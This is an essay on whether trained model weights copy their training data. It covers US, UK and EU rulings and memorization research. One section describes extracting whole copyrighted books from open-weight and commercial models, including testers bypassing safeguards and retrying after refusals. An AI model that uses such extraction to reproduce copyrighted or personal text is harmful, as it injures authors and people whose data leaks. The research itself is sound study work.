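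In *Ross*, Bibas recognized harm to a potential market for AI training data. Thomson Reuters had used its own headnotes to train a Westlaw search function, so the market was more than hypothetical. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports the appeal ruling as a general rule that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. The holding at the start of Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion is narrower. It rests on the headnotes' originality and on Ross's attempt to compete directly by using them for a highly similar purpose. If courts adopt the wider rule, the spread of licensing deals between publishers and AI companies will make unlicensed training harder to defend.

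Chhabria thought the authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* had neglected their best argument, market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can help people generate thousands of new ones that compete for readers without copying anything. Alsup had dismissed this concern two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competitors. Chhabria answered that teaching schoolchildren is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless works in very little time. He still ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. He limited the decision to the thirteen plaintiffs and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

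Under the dilution theory, how much of a work the weights contain and whether training on it was fair are separate questions. The harm comes from outputs that compete with a book, whether or not they repeat any of it. A court could therefore find that training on a romance novel was unlawful even though the model retained none of its sentences, or that training on a memorized reference work was lawful because users never turned to the model in its place.

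Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Ross* will apply. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling matters for generative AI. Before the decision, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed what set the case apart from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the system was not generative, the works were less creative, and the products competed more directly. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the appeals court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but the California courts that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey* may choose whether to follow it.

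### The pirated library and the 1.5 billion dollar settlement

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It chose sets of books from the resulting library for training and kept other books it had decided not to train on.

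Alsup analyzed each of these uses separately. He found that copying books to train a model was fair use, and so was scanning a purchased book, because the digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and no extra copy went into circulation. He found that building a permanent library from pirate sites was not fair use. Anthropic wanted the books on hand for whatever use might come up, which is why people buy books, and each free download took the place of a purchase. Anthropic's later fair use of some of the files did not excuse downloading them. He added that paying for a copy afterward would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

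Meta had also taken books from pirate collections, but Chhabria judged the downloading in light of its ultimate purpose, which was training. He considered the source relevant but not decisive, and left for later a claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network. In *Bartz*, Alsup held the training fair even though some of the training copies came from pirated files. He refused to extend that finding to the pirated copies in Anthropic's library, and said that a trial would deal with those copies and the resulting damages. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) therefore overstates the ruling when it calls lawful sourcing "a threshold requirement" for a fair use defense after *Bartz*.

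His distinction bears directly on inheritance by origin. If weights took on the status of their sources, the piracy would have tainted every model trained on the library. Alsup instead left only the pirated files in dispute. The parties settled in September 2025, before the trial, and their terms followed the same line:

- Anthropic would pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books.
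- It would destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies made from them, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence.
- The authors and publishers gave up claims over past conduct. They kept any claims over what the models output, and granted no license for future training.

The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain a model. Its amount reflects US rules on damages more than any estimate of what the books contributed to the weights. An owner of a registered work can ask for at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, so 480,000 books exposed Anthropic to damages of $360 million to $72 billion. The settlement left out books that lacked a timely US registration, even though Anthropic had downloaded them from the same sites. Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July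 2026.

New lawsuits target how developers obtain data. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that it circumvented technical protections. Such a claim concerns breaking through a barrier, so a finding that the later training was fair would not necessarily defeat it.

### The European exception for text and data mining

EU law lists specific copyright exceptions rather than providing a general fair use defense. The exception that matters most for AI training is Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analyzing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 lets companies as well as researchers make copies for that purpose, on two conditions.

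The miner must have lawful access to the work, for instance through a subscription or because the owner has put it openly on the web, and the owner must not have reserved the right to mine it. For works online, this opt-out should be machine-readable, so that a program collecting pages can detect it. The directive's preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions. A miner may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Under the neighboring Article 3, research organizations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research do not have to respect opt-outs.

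The EU analysis follows a different order from the American one. A US judge can weigh a pirated source along with everything else, or treat it as a separate wrong, as Alsup did. In the EU, lawful access is a condition of the exception, so if a developer lacks it, the copies it makes for training infringe too unless something else permits them. The effect on the market matters less in individual EU cases because lawmakers weighed it in advance and gave owners the opt-out as protection. An author who does not opt out cannot object under Article 4 merely because the resulting model competes with her.

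When lawmakers adopted the directive in 2019, hardly anyone was thinking of chatbots, and scholars have disagreed about whether generative AI fits the definition. The EU's AI Act of 2024 suggests that it does, because the act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. An adviser to the Court of Justice addressed the issue in the court's first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that Google had trained on its articles and that Gemini reproduced them in answers to users.

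Szpunar (2026) is the opinion of an advocate general, who proposes a solution to the Court, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, delivered on 3 November. He accepts that training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them, as *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) had argued it may, but concludes that the mining exception generally covers those reproductions. He also finds no reason to narrow that exception under the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner.

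Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying before and during training. This matters because a conclusion about copies on a developer's servers during training does not automatically apply to a file that the developer keeps and distributes for years. Verfassungsblog (2025) considers it reasonable to argue that a model can be a copy, but had predicted that the Court would probably be able to avoid this "tricky question".

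The Court may avoid the rest of the training issue as well. Szpunar advises the judges to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because the publishers' right covers "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He discusses training anyway to assist the Court, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, notes that the opinion does not bind the judges, who were only starting their deliberations. They have not yet ruled. If they follow his advice on admissibility, European courts will have a respected adviser's reasoning on training but no ruling from the Court.

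Some scholars favor restraint. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals supply AI as a service, and still leave the problems of creators' consent and pay unsolved.

### Memorized items after a permitted use

Fair use excuses a particular use of a work without changing what an object contains. Google's scans were still complete copies after a federal appeals court approved Google Books in 2015. The judges considered whether hackers might obtain the scans and were satisfied with Google's security. The ruling would not have protected Google if it had later put the same files on a public website.

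In *Bartz*, Alsup applied this reasoning to weights. The authors said that each trained model retained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this for his ruling and still found the training fair. He also wrote that the authors would have a different case if the outputs that users saw had been infringing. His ruling is therefore compatible with the copy view, since weights can be a copy of a book and still be lawful to make and keep. The developer's permission depends on certain facts, including effective control over the outputs.

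Those facts can change after training. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who bought the novel, runs its model behind a filter that blocks long quotations. On Alsup's reasoning, the developer has a good defense. If it then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter and extract nearly the whole novel. The weights are the same, but the developer is now distributing them, and distribution is a separate right of the copyright owner. Each person who downloads the weights also needs a defense. Someone who wants to translate emails with the model has a better one than someone who wants to read the novel for free.

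*Kadrey* does not fill this gap, although Meta does publish Llama's weights. Meta's defense was strong partly because testers got so little of the plaintiffs' books out of the models. Lemley and Cooper's results would give the owner of *Harry Potter* much better evidence in a suit over Llama 3.1 70B. Chhabria's finding on the amount that reached the public would help Meta little in that case.

In the EU, the difficulty is the phrase "for the purposes of text and data mining". The Munich court refused to apply the exception to lyrics that stayed in the finished model, because they served no further analysis. A developer can answer that memorization is a by-product of mining, that nobody can yet train a capable model without some of it, and that an exception lost whenever it occurs would be nearly useless for AI. This argument is persuasive for the training as a whole but less so for the memorized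 song, because Article 4 lets a miner keep copies only as long as the mining requires them, and a chatbot does not need a complete set of lyrics to have learned grammar from them. Treating the training as lawful and the retained song as a separate question would respect both the permission to mine and the limit on keeping copies.

Szpunar's approach to outputs also shows that he does not regard lawful training as permission for whatever the finished system does. In his view, Gemini's answers may infringe the press publishers' right if they recognizably reuse an article's form of expression to the point that readers no longer need the original. Google would be responsible if such uses were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them. He reached this conclusion about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web, where no question of memorization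 arises.

Permission under copyright law also does not change the data's other statuses. Even if training on the patient's leaked letter were fair use, the hospital would still owe a duty of confidence and the patient would still have privacy rights. For the million web pages, permission would resolve nearly every copyright question, because the copying during training was the only act that involved their protected expression. If the law allowed that copying, the owners of pages that left no recoverable trace have no further copyright objection to the weights.

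## The view that weights are something new

People who regard weights as something new see the finished file as a record of patterns across the whole dataset, which is neither a copy nor an adaptation of any item in it. They therefore deny that the file needs a legal excuse, whereas a developer who relies on fair use or the mining exception accepts that its copying needs one. Hamburg's data protection authority takes a similar view of personal data in language models.

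### Patterns across many items

The factual case for this view comes from how training adjusts the weights. Both sides in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) agreed on a technical primer that describes the process for Stable Diffusion. The training program works through the images in small batches. It computes the change to the weights that would suit each image, adds these changes together and adjusts the weights one step in the combined direction. The changes for different images conflict, and some cancel out. Training is most efficient when many images share a pattern, because their changes then shift the same weights in the same direction. So the features an image shares with thousands of others tend to have a lasting effect on the weights, while most of its peculiarities do not.

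Copyright does not protect what a model's training images have in common. The US statute excludes any idea, procedure, concept, principle or discovery, whatever form it takes. A painter may study a thousand of a photographer's sunset pictures, work out how the photographer composes them and use the same methods. Even the Munich court in the GEMA cases accepted that weights may store rules of syntax and common word choices.

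The German legal scholars Matthias Leistner and Lucie Antoine add that nobody can locate a specific work in the parameters. Weights do differ from a folder of files in this way, but it's a weak legal test. If the status of weights depended on whether a work could be located in them, a new technique for finding memorized text could make a weights file legally a copy even though the file hadn't changed.

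The view is also attractive in practice because courts can apply the law without assigning any status to the weights. A court can ask whether a developer had permission to copy works onto its servers before training, and can later compare the model's output with the original. It would not have to decide what billions of numbers contain, or whether one memorized chorus affects the status of the whole file. European law may be moving this way on outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* took Advocate General Szpunar's opinion on Gemini as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

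### Getty's claim against the weights

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had scraped millions of pictures from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its two most direct copyright claims. It had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the outputs Getty complained of. Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the weights.

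The UK's copyright act of 1988 prohibits importing an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy", except for private use. It also prohibits distributing one in the course of business. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy solely because training the model had involved copying Getty's photographs onto Amazon's servers. It did not allege that the weights were, or contained, a copy of any photograph. On this argument, the weights inherited their legal status from how they were made, and the statute's wording gave that view some support.

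Mrs Justice Joanna Smith first had to decide whether a file can be an "article". Stability argued the word covers only physical objects. Smith disagreed, because the act defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". She held that this covers cloud storage, even though it did not exist in 1988, since authors would otherwise lose protection whenever someone both made and traded copies electronically.

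Smith then considered whether an infringing copy has to be a copy. Getty relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), which concerned a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case wrote that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that it need not remain a copy. Smith pointed out that he had treated the chip as an infringing copy only while it held the data. She concluded that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some time, even if only briefly.

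Smith found that the weights themselves had never contained or stored any of Getty's works, and described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She considered it irrelevant that the developers had copied photographs during training, and dismissed the claim.

Getty had warned that such a result would let companies infringe abroad and import the proceeds. Smith answered that Parliament cannot have meant to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. Her answer depends on her reading of the definition, so the policy concern remains. After the ruling, the law firm Pinsent Masons published a comment making the same point, that a developer can avoid UK copyright by training elsewhere as long as the model itself stores nothing. The comment added that copyright owners can still sue in the country where the copying took place, and Getty has a separate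 case against Stability in the United States.

### How far the ruling conflicts with Munich

The ruling and *GEMA v OpenAI*, which followed a week later, involved different evidence and different questions, although headlines contrasted them. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could output particular lyrics and argued that the model contained them. Getty did not try to prove anything similar, and Smith recorded that there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of Getty's works.

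She did not rule out memorization by image models. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can output images nearly identical to ones it trained on. According to the primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and "some part" of them for individual images, probably because the dataset contains duplicates or unusual items. The expert witness Professor Brox said that the weights were far too small to store all the training images, which is consistent with their storing a few.

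A photographer who could prove memorization could therefore use much of Smith's reasoning, because the file would count as an article and would have contained a copy. The owner of the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, which researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion, would have a far better claim on this point than Getty had. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* likewise attributes the result to the absence of Getty's images from the weights when the weights entered the UK.

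Smith wrote in general terms that the model "does not store training data", and treated its learning of patterns as a reason to conclude that it held no copy. The Munich judges thought that a model could learn patterns and still contain a song. An English court would have to address this remaining disagreement directly if a claimant presented a memorized work.

The case also shows how the law can act on outputs. Some versions of Stable Diffusion generated pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks, and Getty won part of its trade mark claim over them. Training reinforces patterns that many images share, such as a common watermark. The court could rule on the marks that users might see without deciding whether the weights contained a watermark.

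### The appeal

In the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. She wrote that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and that no court had considered it for an AI model. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its training and output claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

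Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. There is no reported judgment yet.

If Getty wins, weights could infringe because of how a developer made them, whatever they contain. That would be a strong form of inheritance by origin. Smith made findings of fact in case the appeal court disagrees with her, and most of them favor Getty. She found that people had downloaded two of the model families onto UK computers many times, perhaps millions, and that these downloads were imports. She also found that Stability knew or had reason to believe the training data had been scraped without the owners' consent.

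Even then, the rule would cover only weights that reach the UK. Stability also offered Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, a service that ran on servers abroad and sent users only pictures. Smith held that this could not be secondary infringement on any reading of the act. Getty's interpretation would expose companies that release open-weight models in the UK to this claim, but not a competitor that trained on the same photographs and kept its weights on a foreign server.

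### The user's part in an output

Because of Getty's concession, Smith never had to consider what extracting a work from a model proves. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars at Tel Aviv University and the Technion, addresses that question, mainly under US law. It accepts that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but argues that getting a protected work out of a model is not enough to show that the model holds a copy.

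One of their reasons is that courts have cared about whether a work can be retrieved, not just whether the information is present. An encrypted PDF contains all the information in the original, but they argue that it is not a copy if nobody has the key. Standard software opens an ordinary PDF the same way every time, whereas extraction from a model is unreliable and often depends on what the tester already knows. For example, researchers who extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a model prompted it with other passages from the book. Getty obtained images with its watermark by imitating the grammar and structure of its own captions.

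They also compare extraction to experiments that reconstruct a picture someone has seen from a brain scan. The scan contains information about the picture, but the reconstruction program fills in what is missing using what it learned from many other pictures. Nobody concludes that the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. The comparison works best where testers use a second model to complete a blurred result. It fits text less well, because the language model under test supplies the missing words itself.

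Another of their reasons is that the user decides to generate something and writes the prompt, which may itself contain much of the work. US courts usually require a deliberate act before they hold someone directly liable for copying. In the *Cablevision* case, a cable company let subscribers record programs on its servers, and the court held that the subscribers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. An earlier court held that automatically making temporary copies of users' posts did not by itself make Netcom, an internet provider, an infringer.

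These cases help a developer who faces a claim over an output that a user made a deliberate effort to obtain, but they don't settle what is in the weights. The dispute in *Cablevision* was over who had made the recordings, which were on the servers either way. *Netcom* is also an imperfect parallel for training, because a developer chooses its dataset and decides to train on it, while Netcom passed on whatever its users sent.

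The paper is more persuasive on why memorization is a poor measure of infringement. A model may memorize a phone number, which nobody owns. Conversely, it may generate a new picture of Super Mario that resembles no single training image but still infringes the rights in the character. A test that looks only for memorized items would flag the phone number and miss Mario. The authors would have evaluators examine outputs instead and ask four questions:

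- Is the output substantially similar to protected expression?
- Is the similarity literal or non-literal?
- Does it persist across different prompts?
- Would a similar output have arisen without access to the original work?

### A whole book from a short prompt

Llama 3.1 70B is the hardest case for the view that weights are something new, since it generated nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book when given only its first 20 words. Those words are less than 0.03 percent of the 75,000-word novel, and anyone can find them, so defenders of the view gain little by pointing out that the user supplied part of the text.

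A better reply is that famous books appear on the web many times, in full or in quotations. The model may have learned their text as it learns any other pattern, from many training items that agree. This probably explains much of the memorization, since duplication is presumed to be its main cause. But all those items reproduce the same work, which still has an owner. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* itself says that popularity alone does not end copyright protection, which weakens only when expression becomes generic or functional.

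They also concede that some models contain copies. A nearest-neighbor program classifies a new item by finding the most similar items in its training set, so its parameters are the training data itself. They want a neutral test for copies, one that recovers a work without relying on prior knowledge of it, as a PDF reader does. A model that can reproduce the rest of a book from its famous opening comes close to meeting that standard. It would be hard to call that model's weights purely new with respect to the book, even if nearly everything else they encode is new.

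Defenders can fall back on the practical argument that it doesn't matter whether the weights contain the book, because the novelist can sue over the outputs. This works reasonably well for a hosted chatbot, where a company controls what users receive and can block the text. It works less well for an open-weight model, because readers can generate the book on their own computers, where the novelist is unlikely to find out. The developer may also have trained the model in a country that allowed it. The novelist's obvious target is then the company that distributes the file. If the file has no status, she needs another legal theory, such as that the company contributed to its users' infringement.

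A legal claim over a model's output comes too late for a patient whose diagnosis was in a leaked letter in the training data. A court can award damages after the model reveals the diagnosis, but cannot make the diagnosis secret again. The patient therefore has an interest in what the weights can disclose even before anyone prompts the model.

### Developers' own rights in the weights

If weights are new, a developer might expect to own them as it would own a new book or program. Copyright is a doubtful basis for this. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that effort and expense do not earn copyright without some originality. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. People choose a model's data and design, but an optimization program sets the weights, and nobody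 picks a number for what it expresses. The UK's copyright act assigns computer-generated works to whoever made the necessary arrangements, which seems more promising for developers, but they would still have to show that a list of weights is a literary or other protected work.

The EU also has a special database right, which protects investment in collections of independent items that people can access individually. A user learns nothing from a single weight, so a weights file does not fit this definition well. A developer could improve the fit by arguing that the file holds separate works that users can retrieve one at a time, but the developer would then be conceding the copy view.

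There is also no general property right to rely on. In *Getty*, the High Court of Justice referred to English appeal decisions holding that there is no property in information as such, although copyright or database right can protect it.

Calling the weights new does little to help a developer against a competitor who copies them. The developer's best answer to authors is that weights are unprotected patterns that an automatic process extracted from the data. If that is right, the patterns are unprotected against the competitor too. Describing the model as an adaptation would bring other problems, because US law gives the maker of a derivative work rights in what they added, but not in any part that uses the earlier work unlawfully.

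Trade secret law suits weights better. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that offers its model only through a website can meet these conditions even if every item in the training data was public. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy, so the developer of an open-weight model depends mostly on its license. If no copyright or similar right supports the license, it is only a contract, and it may not bind someone who gets the file from a third party without agreeing to the terms.

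## How much training data can be recovered from weights

The three views of weights make different assumptions about how much of its training data a model retains. The size of the weights file sets an upper limit on this amount, and extraction experiments set a lower limit. The lower limit is close to zero for most training items, but nearly the whole text for a few famous books.

### What fits in the file

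A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 terabytes at about four bytes per token, more than 400 times as much. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes. Ordinary text would need very strong compression to reach that size, and it would still be 50 times the size of the weights. So the weights cannot hold most of the data word for word, but they have ample room for individual works. A 600-kilobyte novel is only about 0.0004 percent of their size.

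The file size overstates the room for memorized text, because the same weights also encode grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned. To find out how much a parameter can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048 with equal chances, so it carried 11 bits of information. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, and a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the amount memorized is:

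bits memorized = N × S × log₂ V − Σ log₂ (1 / P(x))

The first part is the information in the whole dataset. The second part is the total number of bits that someone with the model would still need to reconstruct every sequence x, where P(x) is the probability the trained model gives x. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the memorized total rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra file size stored no extra data.

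At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold roughly 30 gigabytes, or some 50,000 novels, if it stored nothing else. Divided evenly among 15 trillion training tokens, that is one bit for every 60 tokens. This calculation extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller, and the number of bits per parameter varies with the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels, which would still be enough for more than 11,000 novels. Both figures are amounts that particular models stored, so the true limit may be higher.

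Morris and colleagues then replaced the random tokens with web text with duplicates removed. Models memorized small datasets. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about individual passages and got better at predicting new text. With the largest datasets, models completed training passages about as often as passages they weren't trained on. This is good evidence for the something-new view of an ordinary passage that appears once. But developers' datasets contain many texts that appear hundreds of times, and an average over all passages is weak evidence about those.

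### Why models memorize some items

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that the share of training sequences that could be extracted grew with the size of the model, the number of times a sequence appeared in the data, and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in the number of duplicates, for example, added about the same amount to the share. In repeat tests on other families of models, the effect of model size was consistent, but the effect of repetition was less regular because of peculiarities in the datasets.

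Repeating a text in the training data makes it more likely to be memorized, because each appearance pushes the weights in a similar direction. Larger models have more capacity to store details of individual texts. A longer prompt can reveal memorization that a short one misses, because the extra context makes the right continuation more probable, even though the weights stay the same.

Distinctiveness probably matters too, although the evidence is less direct. The technical primer in the *Getty* case listed unusual images, along with duplicates, as likely causes of memorization. To predict an unusual passage, a model has to learn that specific passage, because the patterns shared by thousands of typical passages are not enough. The random sequences in Morris and colleagues' experiment are the extreme case. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes research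 which found that, among similar languages, multilingual models tend to memorize more in those with less training data. Still, an unusual text that appears once in 15 trillion tokens shifts the weights only slightly, and later training may undo the shift.

A single memorization rate for language models would mean little because memorization depends on so many factors. Lemley and Cooper cite estimates from 0.1 to 10 percent of training sequences.

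### The first extraction experiments

In 2021, Carlini and co-authors extracted hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare or sensitive, from a language model using only its outputs. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reported similar results for images. The researchers generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, used a statistical test to flag probable copies, and found more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images. These ranged from trademarked logos to photographs of identifiable people, including Ann Graham Lotz. The researchers also trained hundreds of small models to study the causes, and found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, an older type of image generator.

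A later paper on image generation, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), attributes memorization to the system's numerical representation of a user's prompt.

A hundred images are a tiny fraction of the billions in the training data, but they were enough to refute the claim that image models retain only general patterns. The early studies could not show how much of a particular novelist's or photographer's work a model had kept, because they either looked for any training data they could extract or reported averages over random samples.

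### Two hundred books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much 14 open-weight models had memorized of each of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 at random, but the other 100 included works by the authors who sued Meta in *Kadrey* and popular titles that they expected models to have memorized, so the results do not estimate the memorization rate for Books3 as a whole.

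The method slides a window of 100 tokens along each book, moving ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping windows. For each window, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Because they had the weights, they could calculate this from the probability of each token without generating any text. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 percent, or one try in a thousand. To reach even this threshold, a model must give the correct token an average probability of about 87 percent across the 50 tokens.

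They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text that lies in at least one extracted passage. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for the two novels that Lemley and Cooper later contrasted.

| Model | Book | Probability of 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
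| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on both books. As with *Sandman Slim*, little could be extracted from the models for most of the 200 books. For *M. Butterfly* and *The Third Man*, for example, almost nothing could be extracted from any model except the copyright notice. When Cooper and colleagues sampled passages at random from all of Books3, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of them, yet it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. So a developer can be right that memorization is rare, even if an author is also right that the model contains her book.

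Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. Size alone cannot explain these gaps, so developers' choice of data or training methods must contribute. The amount memorized can differ even between books by the same author, as it did for Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the *Kadrey* plaintiffs.

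Even where coverage is high, a person would need the book to extract it with the sliding-window test, because the test gives the model half of each window. To see whether Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *Harry Potter* without this help, the researchers wrote a short program that gave it only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the book's first line. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and each new prompt consisted of up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output. The program used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so it gives the same result every time. The program's only other intervention was to insert the next chapter number at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop.

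The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Books from commercial models

Companies that keep their weights private can train models to refuse requests and can filter what users see. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They supplied a few opening words from each of 13 books and asked the model to continue. Because they could not see any probabilities, they compared the output with the book and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table shows their results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

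| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request to continue the text, but the testers had to bypass the other two models' safeguards. Claude also output more than 94 percent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are in the public domain. In most other experiments, Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10 percent of the book or less, though Grok's 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* still came to about 3,700 words.

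These figures cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the testers used different settings for each. The models are also now more than a year old. The results are still relevant to *Bartz*, where Judge Alsup noted in June 2025 that software screened what Claude's users saw. Within three months, the testers had obtained two whole copyrighted novels from Claude despite such measures.

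GPT-4.1's low figure reflects the service as much as the weights, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The testers recovered more when they restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. With *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the right characters and events in new words. The testers rightly counted none of it, since it is not evidence that the model retained the book's text, though it might matter under copyright law.

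### Near-exact matches and personal data

Most studies count only perfect matches, which misses training text that can be recovered with small errors. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in that data. They extracted 0.61 percent of the passages when they took only the model's most likely continuation and required a perfect match. When they instead used the probability of a perfect match, the rate was 1.42 percent. Allowing up to five changed, added or missing tokens raised it to 2.57 percent. The weights and articles were the same each time, so the fourfold increase came entirely from the counting method.

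The changes are often trivial, such as a space next to a dash. A reader of the novel would not care about them, and a court probably wouldn't either. The study also confirms that more text can be extracted from larger models. The researchers could extract 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 7B, 535 from the 13B version and 4,324 from the 70B version.

Exact wording can matter more for personal data, since a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to somebody else. The study tested Pythia models of different sizes on emails from the energy company Enron. As the models got larger, the exact text of the email accounted for a sharply growing share of the probability of a near-exact match. This is only one dataset and one family of models, but it suggests that larger models recall details more precisely for this kind of material.

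Personal facts are also short. The patient's diagnosis in the leaked letter is one sentence, while the tests on books look for passages of 50 tokens or more. Memorization is harder to detect in shorter passages, because a model can complete many of them without having memorized them.

### Ruling out chance

Researchers check for such lucky completions by running the same test on text the model cannot have memorized. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues ran the books through Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. In Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the test flagged only four small areas, all famous quotations such as verses from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training, and extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. In one of these novels, the most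 predictable of some 62,000 passages had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of appearing.

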